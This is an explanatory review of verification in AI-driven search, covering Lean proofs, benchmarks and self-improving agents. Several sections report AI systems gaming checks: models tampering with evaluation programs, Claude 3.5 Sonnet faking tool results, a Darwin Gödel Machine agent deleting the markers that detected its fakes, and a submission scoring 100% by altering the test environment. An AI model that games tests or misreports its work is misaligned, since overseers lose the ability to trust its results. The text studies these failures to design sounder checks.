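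A decoder can get the same proportions without discarding anything if it multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model will complete a valid string after it. For a this gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and for b it gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the decoder should start with a only 8.3% of the time. In a real language, calculating that chance exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of continuations. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, list several ways to approximate it:

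- Adaptive sampling learns from earlier samples which beginnings tend to lead to invalid strings, and makes those beginnings less likely.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a valid string and proposes random changes. It accepts or rejects them so that each string appears in the right proportion in the long run.
- Sequential Monte Carlo writes many candidates at once and gives less weight to those from which the mask removed a lot of probability.

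In the example, 90 of 100 masked samples would be ab, each with a weight of 0.01, because the mask removed 99% of the probability after a. The other ten would each have a weight of 1. The total weight would be 10.9, and the ab samples would make up 0.9 of it, or 8.3%.

### Whether format rules harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML, and that stricter format rules generally did more harm. Many researchers then worked on correcting the distortion in a model's output caused by masking tokens that would break the format.

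Lee and colleagues tested whether masking was really to blame. They gave models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free answers with answers in four formats. In some runs they only asked for the format, and in others they also enforced it with a mask. These are the averages for six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters:

| Condition | Answers in the right format | Correct answers |
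|---|---|---|
| No format requested | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for a format lowered scores by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by only another 1.6. Better sampling methods can recover at most those 1.6 points. Answers whose length changed most were the most likely to go wrong, and most formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones, so the models may have been skipping steps.

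Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the loss. In one version, the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model think before it wrote the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11.

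Newer commercial models mostly avoided the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano did about as well or slightly better when asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) similarly reports that asking for a format can make little difference to strong models but severely harm weaker ones.

A newer model can still be more sensitive than an older one to an unfamiliar constraint. When a mask forced GPT-5.4-nano to write XML, its average score on mathematics problems fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with phrases such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra, without doing the calculation. When both models received the same prompt, it scored 29.5% and the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%. JSON caused no such drop, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training had concentrated on JSON.

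Format rules can also help. On logic puzzles, some models reasoned more carefully when the format required them to fill in a reasoning field. The results of these format experiments don't apply directly to the type constraints that reduced compilation errors in TypeScript. Those constraints exclude code that cannot work, while a rule about XML only changes how an answer looks.

### Who designed the search space

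Even a search that uses little human knowledge takes place in a space that people chose. Researchers on neural architecture search, which uses algorithms to design neural networks, learned this in the late 2010s. They typically fixed a network's overall structure as a stack of repeated cells, then developed elaborate algorithms to choose the operations inside each cell.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tried random network designs and stopped training the unpromising ones early. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the resulting network had an error rate of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search algorithm. DARTS, another leading algorithm, did better than the random search.

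Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS searches. The worst classified 96.18% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the best 97.56%. Across eight search algorithms, the largest gain over an average random design on these images was 0.69 percentage points, while changes to the training procedure could add more than three points. The people who designed the space had already excluded nearly all the bad networks, so the algorithms could improve little on a random choice.

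Search algorithms can still help. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested larger and harder spaces and found realistic tasks on which efficient algorithms substantially beat random search. A good algorithm helps more when the space still contains many bad designs.

The same question arises again with language models that write programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The first simple method, which asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best one, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which shows the model a random selection of earlier working programs, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve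 ran only once per problem, so luck may have affected some of these results.

On one problem, AlphaEvolve and all three of these methods had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make the search easier. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, so rewriting the problem lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the original search had.

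*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the result did not hold on the three kinds of problem it tested, where these two simple methods did worse than the evolutionary systems. But its own method, which is also simpler than those systems, was competitive with them.

### What would settle the question

h1 needed checks and fast feedback even with the best models it used, which is a strong case for keeping both. The case for prescribed steps is weaker, since a simple loop usually matched them at similar or lower cost. Restrictions that prevent a particular mistake are useful while models still make it, and models soon stopped writing bad imports.

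It is less clear whether a well-designed language or a method for splitting problems still helps as models get stronger. To find out, researchers would have to run the same system with and without the structure on several generations of models. Both versions would need the same budget, with failed attempts counted, and repeated runs on problems that appeared after the models were trained. Comparing an old model in a workflow with a new model in a simple loop can't separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the model.

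The tests of µCUTLASS come close to this design. The language's advantage over raw GPU code shrank with each stronger model. If the advantage disappears with later models, the language will become unnecessary, but if it levels off, the language will still be worth using for any kernel that runs on thousands of GPUs.

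## Whether passing the check means the goal was met

In the tests of h1, even strong models sometimes stopped with a proof that the validator rejected, so developers need checks. But a candidate can pass a check without meeting the goal. The formal statement may not express what people meant, the checker may have a bug, or the check may measure only part of the goal, as most software tests do.

### When the statement is wrong

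Suppose a mathematician conjectures that a certain sequence has a value for every positive whole number. An AI system translates this into Lean but writes "natural number", which in Lean includes 0. If the sequence has no value at 0, another system can disprove the formal statement in a line or two, and Lean will accept the proof.

This happened in a test on the OEIS conjectures that Google DeepMind's group had translated into Lean. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, Adamczewski (2026) announced on a mailing list that the best general model had settled 147 of the 492 conjectures with a budget of $50 per attempt. He had not rechecked the translations. Within hours, one subscriber pointed out the mistake about zero. Another found that a disproof of a conjecture about sequence A379240 was wrong because an AI system had confused two other sequences. A third noted that the French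 word for "positive" includes zero.

Adamczewski recommends scepticism about any conjecture that a model settles for less than $5. The two false disproofs cost about $1 or less, since a faulty statement is often far easier to settle than an open conjecture. For the same reason, faulty statements make up a larger share of a system's results than of the problems it was given. If 50 of 1,000 formal statements are faulty, and a system settles 40 of those and 95 of the other 950, faulty statements are 5% of the problems but about 30% of the results.

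Conjectures about whole numbers are relatively easy to translate, but the risk of mistranslation is greater for objects that depend on long chains of definitions. *h1* reports a short disproof of a formal version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Roughly, the conjecture is that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same general shape as a sphere is a smooth copy of that sphere. The formal version left out the standard condition that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. For example, a line with two separate zeros, both next to the same points, breaks this condition. Spaces of this kind refute the formal version but have no bearing on the real conjecture.

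Other files leave a blank for the answer, as in "the largest possible number is ___". If the agent can fill in any expression, it can write "the largest possible number" and prove a statement that is true by definition. The Meta group behind h1 fixed the answer in advance where it could and did not count these empty results.

Sometimes the original wording has more than one meaning, as the word "density" can. The density of a set is the share of whole numbers that belong to it, but that share may not approach a single value as the range grows. For example, 11% of the numbers up to 999 begin with the digit 1, compared with 56% of the numbers up to 1,999, and the share keeps swinging between about these levels. The set of numbers that begin with 1 therefore has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9, but no density in the strict sense.

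This ambiguity affected DeepMind's work on Erdős problems 125 and 741. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the answer to one part of problem 741 is no for strict density, yes for upper density and still unknown for lower density. Problem 125 counts as fully resolved. DeepMind's nine solved statements come from seven problems, and *FrontierMath Erdős* lists only four of them as unambiguously resolved. For the other three, the agent settled some parts, a variant, or certain readings of the question.

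### Test lemmas and human readers

A test lemma is a simple known fact that should follow from a formal definition, such as the values of the first few terms, which DeepMind's agent had to prove for each OEIS sequence. Test lemmas catch many wrong definitions, but a conjecture can wrongly include 0 even when all the terms of its sequence are right. Testing the conjecture itself on the smallest values it allows would catch that mistake.

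People can also read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, reviewed all 18 statements that an AI system had translated. For the rest, he chose the existing formal version that best represented each problem. A reviewer has to read the definitions too, because the missing condition in the Poincaré statement was inside a definition.

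### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is about whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit within a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof using an unreleased model. Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* reports that they took 88 hours and cites an estimate of at least $10 million for the computing and electricity.

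The dispute over OpenAI's proof is about whether OpenAI proved the right theorem. Few people dispute the logic. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that members of the Lean community ran the proof through checkers they had built themselves and that it passed.

OpenAI's blow-up depends on an external force that pushes on the fluid, as gravity does. The force remains smooth while the fluid's speed grows without limit. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, published an official problem statement with several options. Raj reports in *What is Navier-Stokes, the 90-year-old maths problem OpenAI says it solved?* that OpenAI says its result matches options C and D.

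Most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without any such force. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. On 17 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that the blow-up disappears if the force is removed, so OpenAI's method cannot answer the specialists' question.

There are also good arguments on OpenAI's side. The mathematician Diego Córdoba points out that every known fluid is subject to some external force. He and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to cause a blow-up with a carefully designed force, so OpenAI's system didn't invent the loophole. Silvestre agrees that the proof settles the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote it. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the institute said that the problem had "apparently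 been settled" and that it would deliberately take its time with the evaluation.

Comparing the Lean theorem with the official Navier–Stokes text would not have prevented this dispute, because the text itself allowed a question that many mathematicians considered less important. The faulty Poincaré statement, by contrast, differed from the conjecture that mathematicians had written down. Test lemmas can't detect when an official text allows a less important question, because only people who know why a question matters can judge whether an answer is useful.

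On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a paper claiming a blow-up without an external force. If correct, it would answer the question most specialists care about. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the proof depended on a numerical certificate the team had not yet released. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the claim at that time.

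### When the checker is wrong

Lean's proof kernel is small, but it can still have bugs. Lean's developers fixed two serious ones within a week in July 2026. Either bug would have let a malicious program get Lean to accept a proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an attacker could have "proved" both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation.

Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find the bug that was fixed on 22 July. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the proof kernel, and anyone who could do that already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

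Comparator starts with a trusted copy of the theorem and a submission that may be dishonest. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes how its test set-up, built around Comparator, blocks several kinds of cheating:

| Way to cheat | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Prove a similar but easier theorem | The theorem must be identical to the trusted copy |
| Redefine a term in the theorem | Every definition that the theorem depends on must match too |
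| Assume the result | The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Avoid the proof kernel | Comparator runs the whole proof through the proof kernel again |
| Interfere with the verdict | Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox and reaches its verdict outside |
| Alter the local copy of Lean or Mathlib | Only the source text of the proof leaves the agent's container |

Developers still have to trust the proof kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. The bug fixed on 28 July, which Ramana Kumar discovered, was in the kernel, and an attacker could exploit it even when people used Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that the independent checker Nanoda didn't have this bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated Nanoda bug that had only just been fixed.

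Independent checkers therefore protect better against accidents than against attacks. Suppose one proof in a million triggers a bug in one checker, and one in a million triggers an unrelated bug in another. Only one in a trillion would get past both by accident, but an attacker who knows both bugs can write a proof that gets past both on the first attempt. Models that help people find and fix such bugs could also help an attacker find them. A system that retrains on accepted proofs could find a bug by chance and learn to exploit it.

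Some proofs also skip the proof kernel by design. Lean can let compiled code do a long calculation, which is faster but means trusting the compiler as well. *h1* doesn't accept such proofs. When the Meta group applied the same rule to the rival system AxProverBase, 35 previously accepted proofs across nine runs no longer counted.

### Faults outside a proof

A correct proof about a program covers only the parts and properties it mentions. A team of ten AI agents built lean-zip, a compression library, and proved much of it correct in Lean. One theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that never changed the data, but other proofs cover the compression method.

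The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. A Claude agent did the work, and the blogger removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up early if it knew the code had been proved correct. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs.

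They found no memory faults in the verified code but two faults elsewhere. The part of the library that reads archive files had no proofs, and a tiny file that claimed to hold an enormous amount of data could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other fault was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

This is good evidence for verification, because compression libraries have a long history of memory bugs and the fuzzers found none in the verified part. A theorem about archive files could have ruled out the crash, but no theorem about lean-zip would have fixed the runtime. Anyone who reads that a program is "verified" therefore needs to know which parts the proofs cover and what the proofs assume about the rest.

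### When the check measures only part of the goal

Tests and scores usually stand in for a goal that nobody has defined exactly. If a speed test runs a GPU kernel twice on the same input, the kernel can save the first answer and return it the second time, making it appear extremely fast. The separate review in the µCUTLASS experiments was meant to remove kernels that exploit flaws in the test.

Benchmarks for coding agents have similar weaknesses. In their paper on Veritas, Zhang and colleagues cite a program that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The benchmarks ran their tests in an environment that the submission could change, and then accepted the reported results as correct.

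*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) argues that a check for coding agents needs three properties that are hard to combine. It must be practical to run at the scale of training, reflect what users really want and withstand a model that learns to exploit it. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Language models can judge more of it, but a stronger model can learn to fool them. Human experts are good at judging what users want and hard to fool, but they can't review millions of attempts.

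The team collects training tasks automatically from changes that programmers made to real projects, and many of these tasks are flawed even if no model tries to cheat. Some task descriptions refer to private conversations that the model can't read, and some tests require the program to reproduce a typing error. Flawed tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved, so a task that no model can solve isn't necessarily difficult.

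The team therefore built an agent that judges whether each task's description is clear and whether the tests match it. Against human labels, its best version had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 91% for clarity and 81% for whether the tests matched. The second judgment is harder because the agent has to work out from the code what the tests check.

### What a model learns from flawed tests

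The Qwen Team also reviewed how one of its models reached its answers during training. It had already removed later changes from the projects' histories, since these could reveal the solution, and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it. The model still tried many shortcuts:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
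| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix from outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Most types of shortcut were associated with a lower success rate, perhaps because the model used them more on tasks that were difficult for it. But attempts that retrieved a solution passed more often than average, so training that rewards only passing the tests would make retrieval more common.

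The team added the task filter and a monitor that checks how the model works as well as what it submits. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If these are shares of all tasks, the ordinary test score, which counts both, fell from about 69% to 61% while the model improved. A developer who looked only at that score would have preferred the model that cheated more. Any cheating that the review missed would count as honest work, so the true improvement may be smaller.

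To test web pages, the team used an agent that clicks through the finished page in a browser. A judge that reads only the source code tends to reward longer code, which a model can exploit. Using the page makes that exploit less effective, but the agent still can't tell whether a real customer would like the page.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, so developers must keep improving the checks. This conclusion is plausible for coding tasks, where a check has to approximate what a user wants, but it applies less well to proofs. Lean's rules have worked for both school problems and the Riemann hypothesis, and the July repairs fixed errors in how the proof kernel applied those rules.

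### Generating the checks automatically

If checks need constant improvement, people can't write them all by hand. Veritas is a harness in which a language model writes a separate checking program for each task. The model sees the task and its starting environment but has no correct solution and no attempts to test the program on. Zhang and colleagues give it three kinds of help:

- A list of the evidence that the check will receive. If an agent writes "the booking is cancelled" but the database still contains the booking, the check must follow the database.
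- A library of 19,603 rules that task descriptions often leave out, for instance in finance, law and airline service. A refund task may also require the agent to get the customer's confirmation first.
- Nine principles for writing good checks. For example, an agent that does nothing must fail, and a correct solution must pass even if it takes an unexpected form.

The group tested these checks against the benchmarks' official ones. Because the official checks can also be wrong, it used a task only if the official check accepted a known correct solution, rejected some other attempts and gave the same verdicts in three runs. People also reviewed every verdict that contradicted the expected answer. This left 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

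The group measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of verdicts that agree and pₑ the share that would agree by chance. If half the attempts are correct and the two checks agree on 90% of them, κ is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The table compares Veritas with seven general agent harnesses that used the same language model. A missing verdict counts as an error.

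| Benchmark | Best of the seven others | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas did best on all four benchmarks, but its checks were unreliable. If half the attempts were correct, a κ of 0.47 would mean that about 27% of the verdicts were wrong. The group designed Veritas using tasks from the first two benchmarks, so the lower scores on the other two are probably a better guide to its performance on new tasks.

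When the generated checks were wrong, they mostly rejected correct solutions, which is less harmful for a self-improving system than accepting incorrect ones. But the experiment doesn't show how well the checks would work during training. On SWE-bench, the incorrect attempts were mainly empty answers and correct fixes with one line changed or missing. A model trained against the checks for weeks might find very different mistakes.

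### Why a stronger search finds more flaws

A flawed check is most misleading on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare. Suppose each attempt has a one in a million chance of passing because of a flaw.

Suppose a check wrongly accepts one in a million incorrect solutions. If the problem is beyond the system's abilities, every accepted solution is false. The chance that at least one is accepted is 0.1% after 1,000 independent attempts and 63% after a million. A developer who stops early may never see the flaw in the check, while one with a larger budget may announce a false solution as a breakthrough.

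A better model usually finds more real solutions too, so its results aren't necessarily less reliable. The risk that a solution passes the check without meeting the goal grows when people use better models on harder problems, run them for longer, or train them on whatever passes the check. Training is the most dangerous of these because it can make a rare shortcut common.

Proofs, tests and simulators differ in where the flaws are and how people can find them:

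| Check | What a search can exploit | Best protection |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | A wrong statement or a bug in the proof kernel | People who read the statement and definitions, and several independent checkers |
| Software tests | Untested behaviour, leaked solutions or access to the test program | Fresh hidden tests, isolation and a review of how the agent worked |
| Simulator | Differences between the simulation and the real world | Measurements on real equipment |

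Proofs have the advantage that a longer search doesn't make the statement harder to read. Fresh inputs improve tests, but no number of them will reveal a requirement nobody thought to test. Simulators are the most vulnerable when a search follows their gradients, because each step can move a design further into a region where the simulation is wrong.

How easily people can correct a check's mistakes also matters. When Lean's developers fix the proof kernel, anyone can recheck old proofs with the new version, and developers can rerun old programs on better tests. But if a model has already trained on wrongly accepted answers, fixing the check doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

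## How far these tools reach into AI systems that improve themselves

A self-improving system builds on the changes it accepts, so one bad change can affect everything that follows. The strictest safeguard would be to prove that each change is an improvement before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that would work this way. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a practical version was hard to build until capable language-model agents arrived, and later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proof with tests.

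### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with a program for its tasks, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own code, its environment and a utility function, which measures expected future reward and takes computing time into account. The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can only add axioms, apply rules of logic or record facts about the machine's memory, so they can't insert an invalid step.
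2. These programs can also write new code to replace some or all of the machine's software.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.
4. If it finds one, the machine runs the new code, which may rewrite anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose some new code would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but the searcher would find a change that raises it to 150 if it continued for another minute. Continuing is better, so the machine can't prove that it should switch, provided its axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement too early, because each change it makes is the best available, relative to its axioms and utility function.

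Some of these proofs might be easy. If new code doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove that the switch is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of switching or of keeping the old code.

### Why such proofs are out of reach

The search can take far too long. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among the proof-writing programs in proportion to their probability, and longer programs are less probable. With ten equally likely instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of one in 10²⁰. The search may take on the order of 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber proves that the search time grows at the optimal rate as problems get harder, but this result treats the factor of 10²⁰ as a constant.

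The machine also has to ignore some improvements because it can't prove their benefit. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

For systems based on neural networks, the main difficulty is that nobody can write the necessary axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that considers adding a tool for running tests. The tool might help or might confuse the model. To prove that it helps, the agent would need a precise description of the tasks it will receive and a theorem about how a network with billions of weights will respond to them.

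### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

The logician Martin Löb's work revealed a problem that remains even with perfect axioms. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some logic T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. The natural argument is that the successor's actions will be safe because it will act only on a proof in T, and whatever T proves is true.

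The middle step fails because of a result explained in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). If a proof system can prove that a statement is true whenever the system proves it, then the system can immediately prove the statement itself. It can therefore establish that its proofs are reliable only for statements it can already prove.

To see why, let φ be "opening the valve is safe", and suppose T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ is true". The argument then runs:

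1. If T proves S, it also proves "if T proves S, then φ", because the two are equivalent.
2. T can check its own proof of S, so it also proves "T proves S". Combining this with step 1 gives a proof of φ.
3. Because T trusts its proofs of φ, it concludes that φ is true if T proves S.
4. That conclusion is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S.
5. By steps 1 and 2, T therefore proves φ.

The same argument works for any statement φ, not just one about the valve. If T could prove, for every φ, that φ holds whenever T proves it, then T would also prove "0 = 1".

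A smarter successor is useful because it makes decisions that the original agent can't work out, so the original agent can't check each of those decisions in advance. This difficulty arises in the Gödel machine whenever the value of a rewrite depends on proofs that the new version will find later.

### Ways round the obstacle

A logic can prove that a weaker logic is reliable, so an agent can approve a successor that uses fewer axioms. But each generation then has a weaker logic than the last. If the first agent's logic can be weakened in this way only ten times, there can be at most ten generations of approved successors.

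*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the successor think but not act, so the original agent only has to approve particular actions, not everything the successor might conclude. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the logic. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and presents two that avoid this.

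Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that some such agents have no reason to rewrite themselves. In the simplest case, an agent chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once, and its reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For any plan that includes a rewrite, another plan without one produces the same outward behaviour and earns the same reward, so the agent never strictly prefers the rewrite.

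Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't plan every decision in advance. Their basic proof for an agent that makes one decision at a time assumes that the agent's decisions already fit together well, which is much of what they wanted to prove.

Another approach is to demand less from each proof. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) presents a programming system in which programs can change the rules used to run them. Each change must come with a proof that old programs still behave as before, and Lean's proof kernel checks that proof. For instance, the system accepts a rule that applying a number means multiplying by it, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof exists.

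Lean checks each proposed change separately, so the system doesn't have to prove that all its future reasoning will be correct. But the proof only shows that the change avoids a particular kind of damage. Someone still has to judge whether the change is useful, whereas the Gödel machine would have had to prove it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof and tests each change on programming tasks. It starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model, a terminal, a tool for editing files and the code that connects them. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can rewrite the rest. The system repeats four steps:

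1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, studies a log of the parent's failures and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent implements the suggestion in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

To choose a parent, the system gives each agent the weight

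1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that solved 50% of tasks and has ten such offspring gets a weight of 0.045. One that solved only 20% but has none gets 0.047, so the system is about equally likely to pick either. This lets it return to ideas that looked poor at first.

The main runs lasted 80 rounds. Most of the work used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the test tasks for Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agents gained tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions:

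| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth row matters most for self-improvement. When the starting agent wrote all the changes, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents modify themselves added another 11. But the budgets weren't equal. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run with only the starting agent making changes cost about $10,000.

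The Polyglot scores in the table come from a small set of tasks that the system also used to select agents. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the best agent's 38.0% on the small set probably includes some luck or adaptation to those tasks.

Some improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the Polyglot agent's o3-mini with either of two Claude models, it scored only about one percentage point higher than the starting agent using the same model.

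### Faked test results

In these experiments, when its context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and a plausible result as ordinary text instead of running the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had never run them.

The researchers then used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a solution. The software inserted markers into the log whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the model copied those markers in its own text, a scoring program counted this as a faked tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding faked calls and using real tools.

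One agent scored 1.67 after changes that included removing faked results from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes, because it had removed the log markers that the scoring program needed to detect fakes. The model could still produce fakes, but they no longer lowered the score. The agent removed the markers despite instructions not to change them. The researchers had also hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

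The agent could edit the code that produced the evidence, so hiding the scoring code didn't protect the check. Tests of a self-modifying system therefore need records that the system can't change.

### Later systems

Several successors change how the search chooses or uses agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own. This can favour an agent whose new tool doesn't help much yet but makes later improvements possible. Live-SWE-Agent creates and changes its tools while working on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share what they have learned.

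The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its rules for choosing parent agents or deciding which agents to keep. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure that proposes changes. This widens the search but also gives the system more opportunities to weaken its own checks.

Other projects improve the model and its harness together. In *HELIX* (2026), different harnesses produce different attempts at a task, and the system trains the model on the verified attempts. A retrained model may then need a different harness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that retraining changes a model's mistakes, which can make old checks in the harness obsolete. *HELIX* leaves reliable improvement over many rounds of updating both to future work.

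People can be more cautious when changing systems in everyday use. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support service for supercomputer users in which people propose each change to the harness. Before testing a change, they list the answers it should improve and others that should stay the same. Reviewers can then see whether the change fixed the intended problem without causing others.

### Accepting a change only on statistical evidence

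A higher test score may be due to luck. If a system tests 40 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing by accident, it has an 87% chance of accepting at least one.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof with a limit on this risk over the system's whole life. One version sets the allowed error for test number k at

αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

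The first test may wrongly accept a useless change 2.5% of the time, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These limits add up to 5% over infinitely many tests, so if each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%.

The system can use any method to propose changes, but it has to freeze each candidate before drawing fresh data for the final test. It also can't edit the scoring program, the test data or the record of how much of the error budget it has used. A rule like this could have stopped the agent that removed the markers, provided the rule also protected the log.

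In one demonstration, the researchers trained an image classifier and then tried two rounds of further training at different learning rates. They compared each new version with the current one on 25,000 images drawn at random:

| Round | Only the new version was right | Only the current version was right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,941 | 954 | Accept |
| 2 | 401 | 405 | Reject |

Images that both versions got right, or both got wrong, give no evidence about which is better. The second candidate scored 0.43 percentage points higher than the current version on the data used to choose that candidate, but the advantage disappeared in the final test.

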